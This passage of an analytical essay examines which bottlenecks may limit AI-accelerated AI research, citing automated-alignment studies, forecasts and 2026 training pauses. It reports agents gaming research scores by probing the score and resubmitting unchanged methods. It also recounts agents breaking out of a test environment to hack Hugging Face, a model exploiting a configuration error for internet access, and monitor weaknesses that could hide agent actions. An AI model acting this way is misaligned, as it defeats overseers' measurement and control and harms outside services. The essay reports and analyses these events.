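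Five years of human work would take a year at 5 times the human pace and about ten weeks at 25 times, the speeds they assign to the two milestones. The ten-week estimate assumes that AI already has much of the taste that the lack of a score is holding back, so a year is the safer estimate. Fifteen years of work would take three years at the slower speed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also list some ways to score research. A model could try to replicate a paper or predict an experiment's result before the run finishes. A model whose training data end six months ago could try to name the most promising breakthroughs since then. They concede that ground truth for such tasks seems "really hard to get". But they reply that coding has the same difficulty, since no test fully captures whether code is clean and secure and does what the scientist wanted, so whatever solved the problem for coders might work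 for researchers with a little adjustment. Here they assume that the superhuman coder already exists.

Laboratories can use compute to get some of this ground truth. They can check a prediction about any experiment against its result once the run finishes, and they can run ten rival experiments to see which was the best choice. But these experiments don't show whether any of the results matters.

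### A test of the next step

Anthropic tried to measure judgement using its researchers' work. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude had investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, it picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone off course before recovering. It showed several Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

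These figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better. In the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two results give a rough idea of how the model would do overall. If researchers go wrong at a share m of moments, the model's suggestion is better with probability

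0.64m + 0.20(1 − m)

The model does better than researchers at half of all moments only if researchers go wrong at about 68% of them. If researchers go wrong at a fifth of moments, the model does better at about 29%. Many real moments fall between Anthropic's two groups, so neither group's rate may apply to them.

The second group of moments was a check on whether the judge simply favoured other Claude models, since such a judge would have preferred their suggestions there too. But the judge knew the outcome of the researcher's choice, whereas nobody had tried the model's suggestion. Hindsight therefore counted against the researcher in the first group and in the researcher's favour in the second, however good the model's suggestion was.

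The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models were tested on the same 129 moments. With a sample that size, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points. A firmer test would be to carry out both suggestions and compare the results, which would take chips and researchers' time.

### Research with a score

AI systems have improved much faster on research that a computer can score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The NanoGPT record, which volunteers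 had already improved many times, left much less room for improvement.

A harder example comes from alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, score each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieves:

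score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" and "teacher" are the test results of the strong and weak models, and "ceiling" is the strong model's result when trained on correct answers. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents succeeded in several directions the researchers had expected to fail.

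Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, acknowledges that the team chose a problem unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. People also chose the models and built the tests. On new kinds of problem, the agents' best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while their second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse. The team also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the gain was half a point, within the noise. That trial tested only one idea and used a simple way of eliciting the model's answers, so it is weak evidence that the methods fail at scale. But Wen and colleagues think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they started with.

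The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent ignored the teacher after noticing that the most common answer was usually right. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks. A test that is good enough for judging honest work may fail when agents spend hundreds of hours searching for anything that raises the score.

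*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, and each attempt trained a small model for about 30 minutes. The agents were scored on three to five benchmarks, and the score was zero unless all of them improved. An automatic check rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

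For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked against only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so success depended on how well people had designed the scoring.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 alignment researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for the same benchmarks. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

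In another of their experiments, which bears more directly on taste, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In the weak-to-strong study, giving each agent a different, vague starting point had helped a great deal. The two studies used different models and problems, so it isn't clear whether newer agents need less direction.

Chen and colleagues also ran an early trial closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

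### When many attempts can replace good judgement

Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste, since agents can try many things cheaply. This depends on how accurately the ideas are scored. Suppose 20% of a researcher's ideas work and 2% of an agent's do. If a cheap test always identifies the ideas that work, the agent can match the researcher by trying ten times as many.

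Now suppose the test also passes 5% of the ideas that don't work. Of the researcher's 1,000 ideas, 200 good ones and 40 bad ones pass, so 83% of those that pass are good. Of the agent's 1,000 ideas, 20 good ones and 49 bad ones pass, so only 29% of those that pass are good. More attempts don't change that percentage. Separating the good ideas from the bad ones that pass takes larger runs or human checking, and both may already be scarce.

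Agents also learn to exploit a noisy score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier result. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt.

### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended questions from two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and separate credits for chips to produce a paper. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would. The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

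The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. They weren't short of ideas at the start either, since the human authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents struggled to interpret results. They dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within about ten hours, after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, and then presented weak negative results as real findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

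The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI systems may be better at checking research than at producing it. If so, AI reviews could supply the missing score for training research taste. But both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers could tell good work from bad or would have rejected any paper.

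Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Some of the study's leaders had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw much the same failures. That agent found real-world data, but spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, most of it before it began testing a promising idea at a larger scale. The original researchers had taken months, but Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents. They had not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

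In January, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had reported related problems in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They tried four times to have a chain of six AI agents write a machine-learning paper without help. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The paper from the fourth passed review by people and AI systems at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI first authors.

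The recurring faults in the earlier study included weak taste in designing experiments and a tendency to declare success despite obvious failures. The agents in the later study instead gave up on ideas too early, but in both studies the agents misjudged their results. Implementation was an obstacle only in the earlier study. This fits a shift in the bottleneck from coding to judgement, although the two set-ups were too different to establish a trend.

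### Different limits at the same time

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls research tasks "crisp" if they have clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if they don't. Much work on AI capabilities is easy to score, because researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do something harmful once deployed, but they can't safely release a dangerous model to find out. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal.

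Bowkis and colleagues worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If AI systems learn from human approval, their remaining errors will be the ones people are least likely to notice. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, a company that trusted a mistaken safety assessment might release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. A company could instead train AI systems on tasks it can score and rely on the skill carrying over to fuzzy ones, but it could not directly measure whether the skill had carried over. It could also break a hard judgement into easier ones, but this fails if nobody knows how to combine the answers.

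Anthropic hopes research on scored problems will help with unscored ones. If agents found a form of weak-to-strong supervision that worked across many fields, Anthropic could use it to train them to assess fuzzy tasks. The mixed results on coding and at production scale suggest that the methods aren't yet that general.

The studies found a different limit for each kind of problem.

| Research problem | Source of the score | Main limit on the agents |
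|---|---|---|
| Speeding up inefficient training code | A clock and correctness checks | Little sign of one, up to a 52-fold speed-up |
| Beating the NanoGPT record | A clock and a target | Ideas |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Hidden correct answers | Tests that resist cheating, and transfer to large models |
| Ten known alignment failures | Several benchmarks at once | Benchmarks, which exist only for known failures |
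| Two unpublished research questions | The original authors' opinion | Judging what the results showed |

A laboratory works on all these kinds of problem at once, so it can face several bottlenecks at the same time. A team making training code faster may need only more chips to test more ideas. For a team studying whether a model would deceive its developers, more chips would mostly produce more results that nobody knows how to interpret. Adding agents to that team would also lengthen the queue for human checking.

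Better tests can ease a shortage of ground truth but make latency the bottleneck. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. If each attempt took three days instead of half an hour, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues are therefore concerned that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

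How much this slows AI progress overall depends on how much of the important research can be scored. Much of it may be scorable if Anthropic is right that most advances are incremental. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development needs open-ended research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for an intermediate case in which AI systems rapidly get better at optimising a measurable target but not at finding other kinds of algorithmic improvement. The feedback loop could then run quickly for a while and stall once the remaining improvements were hard to score.

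## Whether the order can be predicted

Forecasters have proposed several orders, though a laboratory that faces several bottlenecks at once is hard to fit into a single one. All of the forecasters expect AI to relieve implementation labour first, so the table starts once writing code takes little human labour.

| Forecast | First | Second | Last | Leaves out | How sure its authors are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
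| Candidate order | Experiment compute | Review, then latency | Ideas or ground truth | Security limits | An untested hypothesis |
| AI 2027 | Compute and latency together | None named | Research taste | Review | Call their main multiplier a guess |
| AI Futures Model | Experiment compute | None named | Research taste | Review, most latency | Unlimited coders speed research 2 to 201 times |
| Epoch AI | Experiment compute | None named | Chip production | Review, latency | Call their evidence low in quality |
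| Forethought | Research tasks AI can't yet do | None named | Compute | Review | 10 to 40% chance of a software explosion |
| Anthropic | Review | Choice of direction | Compute | Latency as a stage, security limits | Think the evidence points to the first two |
| OpenAI | Tasks hardest to automate | None named | Compute | Latency, security limits | Give no odds |
| Cunningham and colleagues | No order | No order | No order | Review, latency | Can't rule out a long acceleration |

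Compute comes first in four rows and last in three, partly because the forecasters hold different things fixed. AI 2027 and Epoch AI examine what research can do with a fixed stock of chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep buying more. Forethought also holds chips fixed, but the explosion it describes starts only when AI can do all of the research, so people are no longer a bottleneck by then.

None of these forecasters claims much certainty. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said he and his co-authors chose a detailed scenario because a vaguer one, though more likely to come true, would be less informative. They wrote two endings partly so that readers wouldn't overestimate their confidence.

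To predict the order of four bottlenecks, a forecaster has to predict which will bind first, second and third. Someone who is 70% sure of each step, with independent errors, should be only 34% sure of the whole order. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time, since four bottlenecks can come in 24 orders.

### Why the order is hard to know in advance

The order depends on starting capacities, as the weekly example showed, and outsiders mostly can't see those capacities. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest unknowns are how fast laboratories' algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among inputs, and how much models contribute to research. Even if outsiders knew all three, they would still know little about how much work a laboratory's people can check.

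Laboratories also react to shortages. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it paused frontier training in August. Anthropic thinks organisations may get better at spotting and fixing bottlenecks, and that this may become their most important skill. A forecast can therefore turn out wrong because laboratories act on it. For example, a laboratory that expects review to run short in six months can use that time to build automated reviewers.

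A laboratory that allocated its budget perfectly would get as much progress from another dollar spent on chips as from one spent on staff or AI workers, so it would have no single bottleneck in the everyday sense. Compute might still count as the binding constraint by the one-per-cent measure, because it would be the largest item in the budget.

The lasting shortages would be those that money can't fix quickly. A laboratory can hand some review to AI systems within weeks, but a data centre and its power supply can take years, and nobody knows how long it would take to invent a training method for research taste. This suggests that forecasts of the order should consider how quickly each input can grow as well as how scarce it is today.

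Different kinds of research run into different limits, as the NanoGPT and alignment experiments showed. The order in which bottlenecks bind for a whole laboratory is therefore an average over its projects, and it changes when the projects change.

### Growth spurts

Even a laboratory that measures its own progress could miss an approaching bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could happen if AI improves some parts of model training and not others. Suppose training needs two processes whose compute costs add up. If their efficiencies are A1 and A2, overall efficiency A is given by

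1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

In an invented example, AI improves only A2. A training job uses 100 units of compute, 10 for process 1 and 90 for process 2. If overall efficiency, A, starts at 1, A1 is 10 and A2 is about 1.1. AI takes 12 months to double A2 the first time. Better algorithms make the AI systems better at research, so the time they need to double A2 halves each time A doubles.

| Doublings of A2 | A2 | Overall efficiency A | Months the last doubling took | Monthly growth in A during it |
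|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | | |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 12 | 5% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 6.6 | 8% |
| 4 | 18 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 13% |
| 6 | 71 | 8.8 | 1.5 | 8% |
| 8 | 284 | 9.7 | 1.3 | 3% |

Overall progress accelerates for about two years and then almost stops within six months, although AI is improving process 2 faster than ever. Process 1 still requires 10 units, so A can never exceed 10. This is Amdahl's law again, but here the feedback makes the limit hard to notice. After 25 months the laboratory would see its fastest progress yet, even though less than a 1.6-fold improvement remained.

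Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and say that one can also end when an algorithm nears a natural limit. If the low-level programs that run on chips are 50% efficient, for example, AI can at most double their efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with work that is hard to check, such as designing new model architectures. If so, hard-to-check work would limit progress after each spurt. Progress would stall until AI learned to improve process 1, which could start another spurt.

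The model also shows why a laboratory's most striking numbers can mislead. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of training code, for example, applies to one easily checked component, and Anthropic says it should not be read as a real-world training speed-up.

### How the forecasts have done so far

The AI Futures Project has published two comparisons of AI 2027 with actual events. One of them, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

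| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in compute | | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| AI's effect on the speed of software research | | Behind pace |

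The 65% depends on how the AI Futures Project averaged its results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so the group averaged across categories instead of weighting each prediction equally. With equal weights, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

Compute and revenue kept roughly to the scenario's schedule, but AI's effect on research lagged. The group mainly attributes the lag to starting the scenario from too high a level, because it now thinks AI was helping less in early 2025 than it had assumed. An early bottleneck would produce a similar pattern.

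AI 2027 also projected that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's main estimate for Anthropic in October was the same number, but the match is partly a coincidence, because METR measured how much faster models improved overall, compared with a period when AI was already giving some help.

Other forecasters were too high on some measures and too low on others. Respondents to an AI Digest survey, covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, expected a score of 88% on the same coding benchmark by the end of 2025, but the best actual score was 81%. They also predicted only about half of AI companies' combined revenue, according to the AI Futures Project.

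These comparisons test speed much more than order. Only the first step has had a real test. By the end of 2025, AI was helping with coding more than with the rest of research, which is consistent with every row of the opening table. Anthropic's own report of a review bottleneck gives some support to its prediction that review comes next, but Anthropic published both together in June 2026.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates far more often than its order of bottlenecks. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved by more than a year within three months, while research taste remained the last constraint. The order may be more reliable than the dates, or there may not yet have been any evidence that could count against it.

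In 2025 Lifland set his own median for the superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's December 2028, to allow for mistakes he hadn't thought of. He now thinks 2030 was closer. The AI Futures Project reports that he still moves the new model's forecasts later to allow for such mistakes, though by less.

### When containment set the pace

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran into a constraint that the opening table does not list. In July, its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code.

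OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while staff secured the research environments and added monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI first wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

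OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In late October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported more weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

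To restart the paused runs, OpenAI needed secure environments, which engineers and AI agents can help to build, and evidence that its models would behave as intended. More chips would not have restarted the runs. The lack of evidence about the models' behavior is a shortage of ground truth. The candidate order puts that shortage last, yet it was holding up OpenAI's largest run while people still chose the company's research directions.

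The pauses were short and affected only the most capable models, and other projects used much of the freed compute. But a pause of the same length delays more work as research speeds up. If a laboratory is working at five times its unaided pace, losing two weeks is equivalent to losing ten weeks of work without AI.

Some forecasters had considered pauses, but none had made them a stage in the order. AI 2027 came closest, with a scenario in which a committee of government and company officials votes on whether to slow down after signs that the AI systems are trying to sabotage alignment research. Lifland told AXRP that the team had struggled to write a realistic ending in which people slowed down for longer than a few months. In reality, a single company's agents escaped, and it stopped some of its training a year earlier than in the scenario.

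AI 2027 also assumed that by mid-2026 the fictional OpenBrain could defend itself against criminal hacking groups and insiders. The AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached that level, because neither is yet secure against current AI agents.

Davidson and Houlden assumed that nobody would pause for safety checks. But Cunningham and colleagues warned in September 2026 that political and social barriers could stop a technically possible acceleration, and Anthropic allowed for a barrier nobody had anticipated.

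In August the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts are for progress as fast as is technically feasible. A safety pause can therefore delay every milestone without proving the forecasts wrong, so anyone checking the dates later will have to estimate how much delay any pauses caused.

How long a laboratory will pause also depends on its rivals. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads, and expects it would slow down itself if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. The production formula does not include such decisions.

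### Chips, power and money

Chip and power shortages appear in more of the forecasts, usually as limits on how fast compute can grow. A laboratory that is short of experiment compute can often buy more, but if the whole industry is short of chips or electricity, extra money mostly raises the price. Compute could therefore bind early, ease as a laboratory spends more, and bind again later when the whole industry runs short.

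The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggest some strain on the supply of chips. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If both trends continued, the largest runs' share of the world's chips would have to grow by a fifth to a half every year. Longer runs could make up some of the difference.

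The strain may already have shown up in final training runs. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed, though it was very unsure, that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Companies' total compute was still growing roughly as AI 2027 had predicted, so they seem to have used the additional chips for other things.

Construction and finance could also slow the supply of compute. Local opposition has contributed to the cancellation of $85 billion of American data-centre projects in three years, according to a count from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Laboratories pay for much of their compute with investors' money rather than revenue, and the economy may not grow fast enough to sustain this spending.

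Anthropic thinks a shortage of chips or power is unlikely to stall progress, but *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, in Tom's Hardware, interprets the underlying point of the company's essay as the need for more compute.

Safety limits can also affect compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that even small delays in deploying models would reduce revenue growth, which would leave laboratories less to spend on chips. A pause in one year could then contribute to a compute shortage in the next.

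Some shortages may start in services that the laboratory shares with everyone else, a kind of bottleneck that none of the forecasts includes. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, and an executive said the company was struggling to add capacity fast enough, according to Anthropic.

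### Forecasts with conditions attached

A forecaster who can't predict the order may still be able to make a conditional prediction, such as "if the substitution parameter ρ is below −0.2, compute binds before judgement". This prediction gives no date, and it can be right for one laboratory even if another meets its bottlenecks in a different order.

The production formula makes this forecast precise. Suppose compute is fixed and the formula gives compute and labour equal weights. Once research labour has grown L-fold, one per cent more compute raises the pace of research L^(−ρ) times as much as one per cent more labour does.

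| Growth in labour | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 100 times | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.0 | 15.8 |

The forecast holds if judgement is a kind of labour, as sceptics of a fast takeoff assume. At ρ = −0.4 and with 100 times the labour, a laboratory gains about six times as much from one per cent more chips as from one per cent more labour, however skilled that labour is.

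In the AI Futures Model, though, research taste multiplies the effect of all other inputs. A one per cent improvement in taste therefore always makes research one per cent faster, while one per cent more compute always adds less than that, whatever the value of ρ. Taste is then the tighter constraint from the beginning, so the forecast fails.

The forecast therefore needs a second condition, that better judgement works like extra labour and doesn't make each experiment more valuable. Experiments could address both conditions. A trial that assigns budgets at random could help to estimate ρ. To test the second condition, a laboratory could give researchers of different skill the same chips and coding help, and see whether the more skilled ones gain more when compute is scarce.

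The growth-spurt model gives a forecast that requires even less information. If AI improves only processes that use 90% of training compute, efficiency can rise at most tenfold, however capable the AI becomes. A laboratory could calculate this limit from its own compute records before the spurt began.

A conditional forecast is useful only if somebody can check the condition in time. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of ρ fell on opposite sides of zero, so the first example is little help for now in predicting which constraint will come first. The laboratories have the records to check many such conditions, but outsiders don't. A laboratory that learns it is about to run short of something will probably act before anyone can see whether the forecast was right.
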